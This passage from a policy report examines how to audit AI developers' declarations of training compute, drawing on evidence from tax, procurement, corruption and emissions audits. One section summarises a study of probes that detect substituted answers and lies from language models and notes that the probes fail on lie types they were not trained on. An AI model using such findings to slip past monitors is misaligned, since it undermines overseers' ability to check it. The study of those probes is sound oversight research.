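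In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken concludes that the reduction in missing spending was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective. The audit rate rose by 96 percentage points and missing spending fell by 8.5 points, so each additional audit saved about 9% of a project's budget. An audit that cost less than that would pay for itself if every recovered rupiah counted as a gain. By Becker's reckoning the gain is smaller, because stolen money is partly a transfer from the village to the thief. The certain loss to society is the part of the road that was not built.

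This calculation has no direct equivalent for compute audits. Recovered money is a benefit in itself, but a corrected FLOP count is valuable only if it makes a developer carry out duties that reduce some risk.

Olken also tried an alternative to professional auditors by encouraging villagers to take part in the accountability meetings. This had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because workers know whether they were paid, while few people can tell how much gravel lies under a finished road. Similarly, an AI company's customers notice when the service is slow but can't see how many chips trained the model. Employees who work on the training runs are better placed to know, so whistleblower protection is a more promising supplement to audits than public scrutiny of published totals.

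### Records kept by someone else

Tax authorities can check most incomes without an audit, because employers and banks report them separately. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference this makes in Denmark. The sample was representative and included over 40,000 tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning that it might audit their next return.

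The working paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports evasion rates of 0.3% for income that a third party also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income. If both rates apply to the same measure of income, total evasion was about 2%, and nearly nine-tenths of it came from the 5% of income that only taxpayers reported. The summary in NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the low total more to the difficulty of cheating than to taxpayers' moral reluctance.

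The experiment assigned audits at random, but not third-party reporting of income. Self-employed people may be more willing to cheat than employees, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% does not measure precisely how much evasion would fall if third parties reported self-employed income. Audits also miss some hidden income, so the true evasion rate on self-reported income was probably above 37%.

Kleven and colleagues found that audits and warning letters led people to declare more of the income that no third party reported. People who had been audited declared substantially more of it the next year, and letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This fits the theory that announcing an audit rate deters misreporting, and it supports using scarce audits on figures that nobody else can confirm.

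For compute, the nearest equivalent to an employer is a cloud company that rents out chips. If cloud companies had to send their billing records to the authority, a computer could check every customer's declaration against them at almost no cost. Auditors would be needed only for mismatches and for claims that no outside record covers. The billing records would confirm a developer's total hours of chip use, but not whether the hours it labelled as customer service were really research. The Danish results suggest that a developer with a reason to cheat would do so by mislabelling its hours.

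Chip sellers' records would provide a different check, because they show how many chips a developer received and therefore the most computing it could have done with its own chips. Five hundred H100s running all year at half their top speed perform about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the EU threshold. If sales and cloud records showed that a developer had access to no more than that, a regulator could accept without an inspection that it had not crossed the threshold in the past year. For a developer with 100,000 chips, the sales records prove only that it could have made many large training runs.

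A developer that owns its data centres is more like a self-employed person, since no outsider records how long its chips ran. Even when a developer rents, the cloud company's records may be less reliable than a large employer's. An employer with thousands of workers would find it hard to keep a false payroll secret, while a cloud company might do much of its business with one AI developer and share some of its interests. Cloud records would be most reliable if the cloud company had its own duty to report and faced its own penalty for a false record.

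### How much access an AI auditor needs

Even with those records, only an auditor inside the company can test some claims, and developers resist giving auditors more access than necessary. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied this trade-off in simulated audits of AI models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* None of their three tasks involved compute disclosures, and "compute" in the title means the auditor's computing power, not the model's training compute.

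In each task, the auditor trained a small neural network, called a probe, to judge the model. Goyal and colleagues varied the size of the probe, how many of the model's answers the auditor could collect, and how much access the auditor had. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's answers. At the next level, it saw how confident the model was, and at the highest, it saw the numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer, which are arranged in layers.

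The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues ran it on 1,650 small models that sort cases into two classes. More answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1, provided the probe was not too small. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference between the groups is defined by the model's answers, so looking inside the model adds little. In this case, a company that refuses access could compensate by answering more questions.

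The second task was to catch a developer that answers the auditor's question with the model's response to a different one. An auditor that saw only the answers did no better than guessing, regardless of how many it collected or how large a probe it used. Goyal and colleagues scored each audit by the probability that it rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average. Access to the layer nearest the answer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the question 0.05. Using more than about 100 questions per model helped little.

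The third task, detecting lies, used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average score was higher with 100 transcripts and access to one layer of the model (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no layer access (0.90). With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, although the score for Mistral, one of the four models, kept improving as the auditor saw deeper layers.

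These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie the probes had not been trained to detect. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. More data often lowered the score on other kinds, apparently because the probes became too specialised. That matters for auditing in general, since a dishonest company chooses which lie to tell. The probes were also trained on thousands of examples that Goyal and colleagues knew to be honest or dishonest. An auditor of compute disclosures has no such collection, because no disclosure has been proven false.

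The second task most resembles checking a false compute figure. A developer could submit a plausible number, or the logs of a smaller run, in place of the real ones. An auditor who sees only the declared total is like the one who saw only the answers, and analyzing that number further won't help. More speculatively, the diminishing returns in the third task suggest that job-level records of chips and hours might provide most of the benefit, and that source code or the model's parameters would add little. If so, an auditor could do without access to the most valuable secrets and lose little accuracy. This would need testing on real training logs.

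### From hundreds of factories to a dozen developers

There are too few large AI developers to repeat the Gujarat trial on them. In a trial of twelve, six would keep hiring their own auditors and six would come under new rules. If false reports were as common as in Gujarat, about two would occur in the first group and probably none in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the result would have to be at least as lopsided as five to none, and at Gujarat's rates the probability of that is below 1%. Counting models instead of developers would help only a little, because one company's disclosures are likely to be true or false together. A regulator would learn more from back-checks, which show directly whether an auditor's report was right.

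Small numbers are less of a problem for central payment, which works the same way for twelve companies as for two hundred. Random assignment is harder. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, more than 40 audit firms were active and more wanted to join than the trial needed, and every certified firm could operate the standard instruments. But few outsiders can interpret the logs of a cluster with tens of thousands of chips, and an auditor might need months and help from the developer's own engineers to understand one company's system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years in such complex settings. Auditors then don't have to start again each year, but the developer has more time to win them over.

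They also note that auditors have better reasons to protect their reputation when a few large firms dominate the audit market, as would probably happen with AI. But they add that recent American history shows these reasons are not enough without oversight. Financial auditing is the usual example of such a market, and the client also chooses and pays the auditor there.

A back-check would catch less in an audit of a training run. In Gujarat, the second team took its own sample from the same pipe or chimney, so it did not depend on the factory's records. A training run is over by the time an auditor arrives, so a second auditor can only reread the same logs. That would expose an auditor who skipped the work or hid a problem, but not a developer that altered the logs before either auditor saw them. To catch that, the second team would need records the developer could not alter, such as cloud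 bills or meter readings that an outsider saved during the run.

Auditing every company is much easier when there are so few. Auditing all twenty developers in the earlier example would cost €40 million, which is small compared with the yearly turnover of even one of the largest. The Indonesian trial suggests that auditing them all would reduce misreporting, but would not eliminate it if developers expected auditors to overlook things or regulators to be lenient.

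Gujarat's regulator also had more power over the plants than the European Commission has over AI developers. It had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, and each plant in the trial had less than about $2 million of capital. The Commission's power to fine AI developers is new, and a large developer can afford to contest a fine in court for years. If developers doubt that a false figure will lead to a penalty, better auditors will give the Commission more accurate numbers but may not change what developers do.

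## Procurement audits and regulatory inspections

Governments already audit thousands of companies that sell to them, and they inspect many more that don't. Both practices could cover an AI developer's compute records, audits through a purchasing contract and inspections through the AI Act. Audits check that the government paid the correct price and let it recover any overpayment, while inspections check that the company obeys the law and can lead to penalties if it doesn't.

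| | Procurement-style audit | Regulatory inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Contract or purchasing law | Statute |
| Subject of the check | The supplier's costs and prices | Compliance with legal duties |
| Who benefits | The buyer and its taxpayers | The general public |
| Information at the start | A priced proposal, often past invoices | A notification, complaints, test scores |
| Choice of cases | Contract size, risk and sampling | Suspicion, outside alerts or chance |
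| Remedy | Lower price or refund, sometimes a penalty | Orders, fines, withdrawal of the product |
| Who pays | The buyer, which may also refund the supplier's costs | The authority; the company bears its own costs |

Procurement audits can cover only developers that sell to the government, because a supplier accepts the audit clause when it signs the contract. A regulator can inspect a developer without its consent but usually starts with less information. A buyer's auditor can compare a proposal with the supplier's invoices for earlier orders, while the European Commission has little more than the developer's notification, if the developer has submitted one.

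The buyer also has a financial reason to audit. In the inspection game described earlier, an audit is worth its price if the misreporting rate exceeds c / (d × B), where B is the value of detecting a misreport. If an audit costs €2 million, detects 60% of overcharges and recovers €40 million from each one it detects, it is worth its price when more than 8.3% of suppliers overcharge. An inspector usually keeps none of the money it recovers, so how often it inspects depends on its budget and instructions.

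### Auditing a supplier's costs

Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, studied a regulated firm that knows more about its costs than the regulator that sets its prices. The regulator can later pay for an audit to observe the firm's actual costs. Its best policy is to audit when the firm reports high costs and to order a refund if actual costs are lower than the report implied.

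As a simplified example, suppose a job costs a supplier either €60 million or €100 million, with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which. The buyer needs the job done in either case, so without audits it has to pay €100 million, and a low-cost supplier keeps €40 million as profit.

Now suppose the buyer audits a fraction p of the suppliers that report €100 million, and reclaims €40 million from any that lied. A low-cost supplier that lies can expect to keep (1 − p) × €40 million. The buyer can therefore get an honest report by offering that much profit to a supplier that admits to low costs. If p is 50%, this profit falls from €40 million to €20 million.

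Raising the chance of an audit by one percentage point saves the buyer €400,000 when the supplier has low costs, and costs the buyer 1% of the price of an audit when the supplier has high costs. The two cases are equally likely, so auditing saves money on average if an audit costs less than €40 million. Audits are worth buying below that price even though no supplier in this example lies and every audit confirms the reported €100 million, because they let the buyer pay low-cost suppliers less.

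If a supplier caught overstating its costs only has to refund the overcharge, the buyer must audit every high-cost report to remove all the profit from overstating. If the buyer can also charge a penalty equal to the overcharge, auditing half of those reports is enough. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) shows that Becker's argument for rare audits and heavy penalties applies here too, but that the low-cost supplier keeps some profit when the law limits penalties.

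### Paying for a cost that the buyer can see

*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) assumes that the buyer sees the supplier's final cost but not its effort to reduce that cost. A €100 million bill could come from an efficient supplier that made no effort to save or from an inefficient one that worked hard to do so.

Suppose the efficient supplier would spend €100 million without special effort and the inefficient one €120 million. Each can reduce its spending, but the effort required grows with the square of the saving. A supplier would need €2.5 million to compensate it for the effort of saving €10 million, and €10 million for the effort of saving €20 million. The buyer doesn't know which supplier it faces, so it offers terms that the inefficient one would only just accept.

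| Supplier's share of each euro saved | Saving | Saving minus trouble | Profit of the efficient supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (fixed price) | €20 million | €10 million | €20 million |
| 50% | €10 million | €7.5 million | €10 million |
| 0% (all costs reimbursed) | €0 | €0 | €0 |

A fixed price makes the supplier work hard, but it also gives an efficient supplier a large profit. Reimbursing all costs removes both the effort and the profit. Moving from a fixed price to splitting costs evenly loses €2.5 million of possible savings and reduces the efficient supplier's profit by €10 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the supplier is to be efficient.

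The buyer can do better by offering a menu of contracts. An efficient supplier chooses a nearly fixed price, while an inefficient one chooses a contract in which the buyer shares any overrun. Laffont and Tirole (1988) later summarised the result as linear sharing, in which the supplier bears a constant fraction of each euro above its estimate. In practice, a short menu may be enough. *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort* reports Rogerson's 2003 result that one fixed-price contract and one cost-reimbursing contract together capture at least three-quarters of the surplus from the ideal menu if costs are uniformly distributed.

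In these models, a buyer needs to see a supplier's accounts before it agrees a price, and afterwards if the payment depends on costs. Once it has agreed a fixed price based on good information, it has little reason to keep checking.

Even a buyer that sees a supplier's total costs may not know what they include. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, studied suppliers that inflate their bills with needless salaries or equipment from other projects. The best contract they find allows some padding, because eliminating it would leave more profit to low-cost suppliers. They also describe a 1989 case in which the US government recovered $200 million from Sundstrand, a defence contractor that had mixed commercial costs with government ones. An AI developer could mix GPU-hours from different uses in the same way.

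### When the supplier reports computation

In these models, a supplier gains by inflating its bill, so its auditor examines high reports, but an auditor of compute thresholds has to examine low ones because a developer can appear to stay below a threshold by reporting too little.

A government that buys a chatbot also loses nothing directly if the developer understated the training compute, since it gets the same model at the same price. The value to the buyer of catching a misreport, B, is then close to zero, and no misreporting rate would make a €2 million audit worthwhile. The avoided safety duties would have protected other people, most of whom aren't party to the contract. The purchasing office therefore needs a law or a government instruction to give it a reason to audit.

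The usual remedy fails for the same reason. The buyer can recover an overcharge, but a false FLOP count doesn't create one. The US government can claim triple damages for fraud under the False Claims Act, but that doesn't help much if the loss is near zero. The contract would have to set a fixed sum owed for a false certificate.

Laffont and Tirole's problem of hidden effort also arises when developers declare how much computation they used, because a low total may reflect either better methods or an omitted run. An auditor can tell which from the logs, but not from test scores.

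Armstrong and Sappington also discuss regulators that the firm can bribe. The firm will pay up to the profit it gains by hiding information, so the government can deter bribery either by rewarding the regulator for disclosure or by reducing that profit. For compute, reducing the profit would mean phasing in safety duties instead of imposing them all at 10^25 FLOP. A developer would then save less by reporting a false figure, so the auditor's silence would be worth less to it.

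### Certified data at the Pentagon

In US defence purchasing, the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires some contractors to certify that their cost or pricing data are "accurate, complete, and current". These data include labour costs, recent invoices and catalogue prices. If the data are defective, the government can lower the price by the amount they added. A contractor that knowingly submitted defective data also owes a penalty equal to the overpayment.

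If contractors caught cheating must refund the gain and pay a penalty of equal size, cheating stops being profitable only when the government catches at least half of it (p × d ≥ 50%, where p is the share of contracts audited and d is the share of false figures auditors find in them). If auditors find 60% of false figures, they would have to audit 83% of contracts. Fraud cases can bring larger penalties, so the required audit rate may be lower.

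The act covers only contracts above a threshold, which *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) gives as $2 million. The paper also reports that defence bills in both houses of Congress proposed raising it to $10 million. Companies have already kept contracts below the threshold. Between January 2017 and June 2019, the spare-parts supplier TransDigm arranged for 95% of its military contracts to fall below it. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the high threshold and other loopholes allowed TransDigm to make $20.8 million in excess profit. An AI developer could similarly split its work into several models that each stay below a compute threshold.

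Commercial products are exempt whatever their price because competition is supposed to keep their prices down. Toh and Gledhill object that Congress has stretched the exemption to military products "of a type" that the public uses, and that only a few companies sell the most advanced AI models. The theory is reasonable for prices, but competition gives no assurance that developers' FLOP counts are accurate, because customers don't compare developers on that basis.

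The Cost Accounting Standards, a separate set of rules, govern how contractors divide costs between their contracts. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports that since 30 June 2026 the standards have applied in modified form to contractors that receive at least $35 million in covered contracts in an accounting period, and in full to those that receive at least $100 million. The thresholds were previously $2.5 million and $50 million. The board that writes the standards estimated that raising the lower threshold would exempt about 60% of the business units then covered, according to Morgan Lewis. AI developers have no comparable standard for dividing GPU-hours between research, safety work and customer service, so an auditor checking those labels would have less guidance than a cost auditor.

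The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) does most of the checking. It examines proposed prices before the government signs a contract and actual costs afterwards, and it advises the officials who negotiate with contractors. DCAA says it oversees about 9,000 contractors.

The DCAA has also used private accountants for some audits of past costs since 2020. It had planned to give them 100 audits a year at first and 200 a year from 2021, according to Inside Government Contracts (2025), but gave them fewer, partly because it had begun to choose audits by risk, which left fewer to do. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DCAA had largely cleared its backlog of these audits by the end of fiscal year 2018, before any private accountant started. DCAA officials credited risk-based sampling for much of this. Better selection thus did more than extra auditors to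 clear the backlog, much as better targeting did in the Gujarat inspections.

GAO notes that the Pentagon's inspector general found limitations in the quality of the private auditors' work. The recommendations in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (2025) remained unresolved because the DCAA's director disagreed with them. The inspector general's review provided a check on the private audits but could not force the DCAA to act on the findings.

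### Seven dollars saved for each dollar spent

DCAA's *Management Discussion and Analysis* reports that in fiscal year 2025 the agency examined $788.4 billion in contract costs and identified $5.3 billion in savings, or $7.60 for each dollar it spent. Reynolds's *DCAA Annual Report to Congress* gives $7.50, citing the agency's own report. For the previous year, BDO's *DCAA FY24 Report to Congress* gives a return of $7.20 overall and $11.70 for audits of proposed prices. The higher return on audits of proposed prices fits the models above, in which the buyer needs information most before it agrees to a price.

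DCAA calculates this return itself, and the number depends on what counts as a saving. Its auditors questioned $18.8 billion of costs in 2025, but the report to Congress counted only $5.3 billion of that, or 28%, as savings. A DCAA information page labels the full $18.8 billion "Net Savings", which would make the return about $27 per dollar.

There is also no record of what the government would have paid without an audit. Its negotiators might have refused some of the questioned costs anyway, and a contractor that expects an audit may start with a higher claim so that it has something to give up. Both effects make the return look too high. Deterrence makes it look too low, because an overcharge that a contractor never attempts does not appear as a saving.

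Another objection is that most of the saving is a transfer from contractors to taxpayers. Under Becker's accounting, society gains only if the transfer has some other benefit, such as lower taxes. Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate that each dollar of tax in developed countries does about 30 cents of additional damage to the economy. The $5.3 billion saving would then be worth about $1.6 billion to society. The audits cost about $700 million, or $920 million including the damage from the taxes that fund them, so the return falls from $7.50 to about $1.70 per dollar. This still leaves out the time contractors spend on audits.

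These returns are little help in judging the value of a compute audit, which would return no money to the budget even if it exposed a false figure that mattered greatly to public safety.

### Random audits in Brazil

Measured changes in behaviour are better evidence of an audit programme's value than the return an agency reports for itself. Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for one or two weeks. The auditors check how the municipality spent federal money, and the comptroller publishes the findings and shares them with other authorities.

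Brazil's federal government chose municipalities to audit by lottery, and by February 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used the repeat audits to measure the effect of the earlier ones. Among municipalities drawn in the same lottery, those audited before had 8% less corruption than those audited for the first time. They were also 20% more likely to have faced later legal action, such as a conviction or a police crackdown.

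In the working-paper version, Avis and colleagues estimate that the audits reduced corruption by R$567,135 a year per municipality. The average municipality received R$15 million a year, and officials diverted about 30% of it. Reducing that by 8% accounts for roughly R$360,000 of the estimate. The rest comes from spillovers, mainly to municipalities with local media, where each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. In their model, 72% of the total reduction comes from the legal costs that officials expected, and a smaller share comes from elections.

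Avis and colleagues found no reduction in mismanagement from the audits. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the same audits did little to reduce corruption among bureaucrats, and that in the short run they improved only management practices in highly corrupt municipalities. The findings on management differ, perhaps because the researchers measured it differently.

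A separate experiment tested the threat of an audit. In May 2009, the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, drawn at random, a year later. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found in *Audit risk and rent extraction* that raising the yearly audit risk by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption by about 10 points and the share of purchases with signs of corruption by about 15 points. The quality of basic health services and compliance with the eligibility rules for cash transfers did not change measurably.

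This agrees with the models in which an announced audit rate deters misreporting, and with Olken's result from Indonesian road projects. The legal consequences seem to have mattered in Brazil, though the risk of prison deters a mayor more than the risk of a fine deters an AI company.

### A longer checklist for auctions in Chile

In Chile, audits changed behaviour in a way the auditors did not want. Public bodies there can buy through an open auction or give a contract directly to a supplier they choose. The government prefers auctions because they are more transparent and competitive. But the audit protocol contained 53 possible checks for auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts.

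*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) studied how audits affected the choice between auctions and direct contracts. In 2011 and 2012, the comptroller gave each public body a secret importance score and audited more of those above certain cutoffs. Bodies just above a cutoff should otherwise resemble those just below it, so a difference in their purchasing is probably an effect of the audits. Being just above a cutoff raised the probability of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points and lowered the share of spending that went through auctions by 6.9 to 8.9 points. Nearly all of that share went to direct contracts instead.

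The direction of the effect is clearer than its size per audit. Dividing the change in auctions by the change in audit probability implies that one audit moved 38 to 49% of a body's spending away from auctions, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable because the cutoffs affect audits too weakly. More than half of the shift went to contracts that buyers justified as emergencies, an excuse that is hard to check later, and more contracts went to existing suppliers.

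Extra audits of 105 contracts supported the explanation. Auctions received more than twice as many checks as similar direct contracts and had twice as many recorded infractions. Formal punishment was rare, but 73% of the purchasing officers surveyed considered the overall consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of a year's income. An officer who makes occasional mistakes can avoid these consequences by choosing the procedure with fewer steps.

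A compute audit could create the same incentive. If auditors checked 50 items for a large declared training run but five for work the developer labels "experiments", developers would have a reason to label more of their work that way. They might also keep fewer records, or move training from rented chips to their own data centres. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking a similar number of steps under each procedure, or examining the reasons given for using the shorter one. An AI auditor could extend Dean and Larsen's sampling by compute to all jobs, whatever their label, and ask for evidence whenever a label exempts a job from the total.

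### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers of inspection that do not depend on a contract. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which is itself an offence. The Commission can therefore ask for the compute total and the logs if it suspects a developer that has not notified it of any model.

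Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. An evaluation is better suited to measuring what a model can do than how much compute went into it. Source code may show how the training worked, but the number of chip-hours is in the operating records, which the Commission would have to request under Article 91. Neither article mentions entering a data centre.

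The Commission can then order a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer for refusing to provide information or access. These powers are much stronger than a buyer's right to a refund, and they also apply to developers that sell nothing to governments.

No evaluation, order or fine over a compute figure has been made public since enforcement began in August 2026, although the Commission could have requested information without announcing it. Models placed on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so the first cases will probably concern newer models. Developers can only guess at the audit rate for now. The Brazilian results suggest that they will revise their guess when the Commission first takes action against one of them.

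### A compute clause in a government contract

A purchasing clause could supplement these powers. The developer would certify the model's training compute at signing and list the runs behind it, to the same standard of accuracy and completeness as for defence prices. The government could then inspect the GPU-hour records and cloud bills for perhaps three years. A central audit office, rather than the department buying the model, would choose which developers to audit, partly at random. It could send its own staff or private auditors it selects and pays, and would recheck a sample of their work.

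In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for US federal agencies, proposed a contract clause on AI. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the clause would require contractors to document their AI systems and accept unannounced automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. The summary lists no duty to disclose training compute, but the clause could be extended to include one. After receiving comments, GSA postponed the clause to a later update of its contracts.

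A compute clause would deter only a developer with enough government business to lose. The developer in the earlier example gains €30 million from a false figure, and auditors catch 60% of the false figures they check. Suppose half the revenue from its government contract is profit, and it loses the contract if its certificate is found to be false. If an audit is certain, the contract must be worth at least €100 million to deter the lie. At an audit rate of 25%, it must be worth at least €400 million.

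Few developers are likely to have contracts that large. Toh and Gledhill report that in 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their AI models, an average of at most $200 million each. The government may spend less than that. Losing a €200 million contract would deter the lie in the example only at an audit rate of 50% or more. For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, such a contract is 0.5% of annual sales. Exclusion from all government business would be a stronger threat, especially if other customers took it as a warning.

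Under some contracts, agencies have even less to withhold. In 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of its chatbot service for $1 each. Its $200 million Pentagon award was a fixed-amount agreement under a special authority for prototypes. Toh and Gledhill say this authority exempts such agreements from the requirement to provide certified cost data. The Pentagon's spending through it grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. A compute clause would miss many important contracts unless it explicitly covered these agreements.

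Developers that publish their models for anyone to download can avoid the clause, since a government can use them without buying them. Companies that keep a model for internal use and foreign developers that don't sell to the government can also avoid it. The draft GSA clause would reach somewhat further, because it makes a contractor responsible for the AI services it uses, including services from developers that have no government contract.

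Smaller developers that depend on public customers are the best candidates for procurement audits. The AI Act's €15 million maximum fine could not deter a company with €200 million in turnover, but a €100 million government contract would be half its turnover. European governments could ask such a supplier to certify its training compute even if it claims to have used less than 10^25 FLOP.

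## Third-party verification in emissions trading and finance

Procurement audits and regulatory inspections depend mostly on government staff. In emissions trading and financial reporting, private firms do the routine checking, and the company they check usually pays them. Emissions verifiers in the EU have worked this way for about twenty years, and financial auditors for much longer. Both fields cover thousands of companies, so they provide better evidence than AI does on what routine verification costs. They also include some well-known cases in which verification failed.

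### How a plant's emissions report is verified

The EU Emissions Trading System requires large polluters to surrender one tradable allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, as Ireland's EPA explains in *ETS Monitoring, reporting and verification*. Each tonne missing from a plant's report therefore saves it the price of an allowance. Burning fuel at more than 20 megawatts is one of the activities that can bring a plant into the system (European Commission, 2022).

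Panteia's *Onderzoek regeldruk Europese emissiehandelssysteem* (2025), a study for the Dutch climate ministry, describes the yearly routine. The plant's operator first writes a monitoring plan that sets out how it will determine the plant's emissions, and the Dutch Emissions Authority must approve it. Most operators calculate emissions from fuel records rather than measuring them in the chimney. For example, the operator of a plant that burns 10 million gigajoules of natural gas multiplies that by about 56 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule and reports 560,000 tonnes.

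An accredited private verifier then checks that the report contains no errors and that the plant followed its approved plan. The verifier must visit the site unless the authority allows it to skip the visit. It also confirms the plant's emissions total in the EU's registry, and that total determines how many allowances the plant owes. The authority does its own checks, which can include the plant's accounts of fuel purchases. In 2024, administrative checks covered 289 of the 326 Dutch plants and physical inspections covered 41.

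A compute declaration resembles an emissions report in that the company calculates a physical total from records of its own equipment, and a lower total can save it money. But the savings from underreporting emissions grow in proportion to the amount hidden. If an allowance costs €70, the gas plant saves about €2 million by hiding 5% of its emissions, and every other plant has a similar motive. A developer gains from hiding 5% of its compute only if that takes it below a threshold.

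The plan approved in advance is the part most worth copying. The European Commission lets AI developers describe their own estimation method when they notify it of a model. If developers had to agree a counting plan with the Commission before a large training run, the two sides would settle early such questions as whether discarded versions of the model count. The auditor could then check the total against the plan without arguing over lenient interpretations.

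According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, aircraft operators that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year can submit a report generated automatically by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, without further verification. Eurocontrol has its own data on their flights, just as employers who report wages in Denmark have their own data on what they pay. Cloud companies could generate similar reports for developers that rent all their chips.

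### The cost per plant and per tonne

Panteia surveyed the contacts for 89 of the 326 Dutch plants about their costs in 2024. Verifying a plant's annual emissions report took an average of 24 hours of staff time and €6,178 in outside fees, for a total cost of about €7,700. Across all 326 plants, this came to €2.5 million, or 12% of what they spent on administering the scheme. They spent nearly twice as much on measuring their emissions as on verification. The companies estimated these costs themselves, and Panteia left out a few extreme answers.

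If a verifier charged every plant €7,700, the fee would be 31 cents per tonne for a plant that emits 25,000 tonnes and 1.5 cents for one that emits 500,000. Fees presumably rise somewhat with size, but not enough to remove the larger plant's advantage. *Monitoring, reporting and verifying emissions in the climate economy* (Bellassen, 2015) reviewed the rules of 15 carbon pricing schemes and found that the size of the source was the main influence on the cost per tonne in all of them. Many schemes had provisions to limit the effort spent on small sources, but economies of scale largely outweighed them. *Review of the experience with monitoring uncertainty requirements* (Shishlov and Bellassen, 2015) reports that costs for carbon offset projects range from several cents to €1.20 or more per tonne, depending on the type of project.

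*Assessment of Costs to UK Participants of Compliance with Phase III* (Talbot, 2016) surveyed British plants for the government and found the same pattern. The table shows all of the plants' administrative costs, of which verification is only a part.

| Plant's yearly emissions | Average cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| Under 25,000 tonnes, in the opt-out scheme | £2.19 |
| Under 25,000 tonnes, in the main scheme | £2.83 |
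| 25,000 to 50,000 tonnes | £0.59 |
| 50,000 to 500,000 tonnes | £0.34 |
| Over 500,000 tonnes | £0.03 |

The opt-out scheme exempted small plants from some of the main scheme's requirements, including verification. Its members bore 10% of the administrative costs but produced only 1% of the emissions, so accepting their figures without verification added little uncertainty about total emissions. Their costs seem to have been lower than those of similar plants in the main scheme, although the difference was not statistically significant.

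Exempting small companies from audits would be riskier for compute than for emissions. The operator of a small plant can hide only a small amount of pollution, but a small developer with one model just over a threshold has a strong motive to lie. Small developers would also find audits hardest to afford. At the €2 million assumed in earlier examples, an audit would cost 1% of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of €200 million, and 0.005% for one with €40 billion. Audits of small developers would probably have to be paid for from a common fund.

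Panteia and Talbot measured what verification costs but did not estimate how many false reports it prevents. If verification stopped the gas plant in the example from hiding even 1% of its emissions, it would protect about €390,000 worth of allowances for €7,700. But the plants might have reported honestly without it, since the authority checks most of them anyway.

### Forged coal tests in China

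China's national carbon market began trading in 2021 and at first covered only power companies. That July, reports showed that a technical service company, Zhongtan Nengtou, had falsified emissions data and helped its clients manipulate theirs, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. From October to December, the environment ministry sent out 31 inspection teams, which checked documents and collected and tested coal samples. In March 2022 it published its findings on four firms, which Dialogue Earth names as Zhongtan Nengtou, SinoCarbon, Qingdao Xinuo and Liaoning Dongmei.

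Reuters reported accusations of forging test reports, making false coal samples and writing distorted conclusions, and clarified in a corrected version of its story, *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data*, that not every accusation applied to every firm. S&P Global (2022) described the cases as ranging from incompetence to active falsification. The ministry said that SinoCarbon employees signed verification reports without having taken part in the work, and that the firm ignored falsified tests and obvious calculation mistakes. China Daily reported that Qingdao Xinuo's staff only "walked around" and "took some photos" on their site visits, and that the firm claimed to have checked coal records that did not exist.

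The rules gave plants a strong reason to cheat. A plant without proper coal tests had to assume a carbon content of 0.03356 tonnes per gigajoule, a high value that S&P Global (2022) later blamed for triggering the falsification. At that value, a plant burning coal with 10 million gigajoules of heat would have to report 1.23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, because each tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of the gas. A test certificate showing 10% less carbon would save the plant 123,000 allowances.

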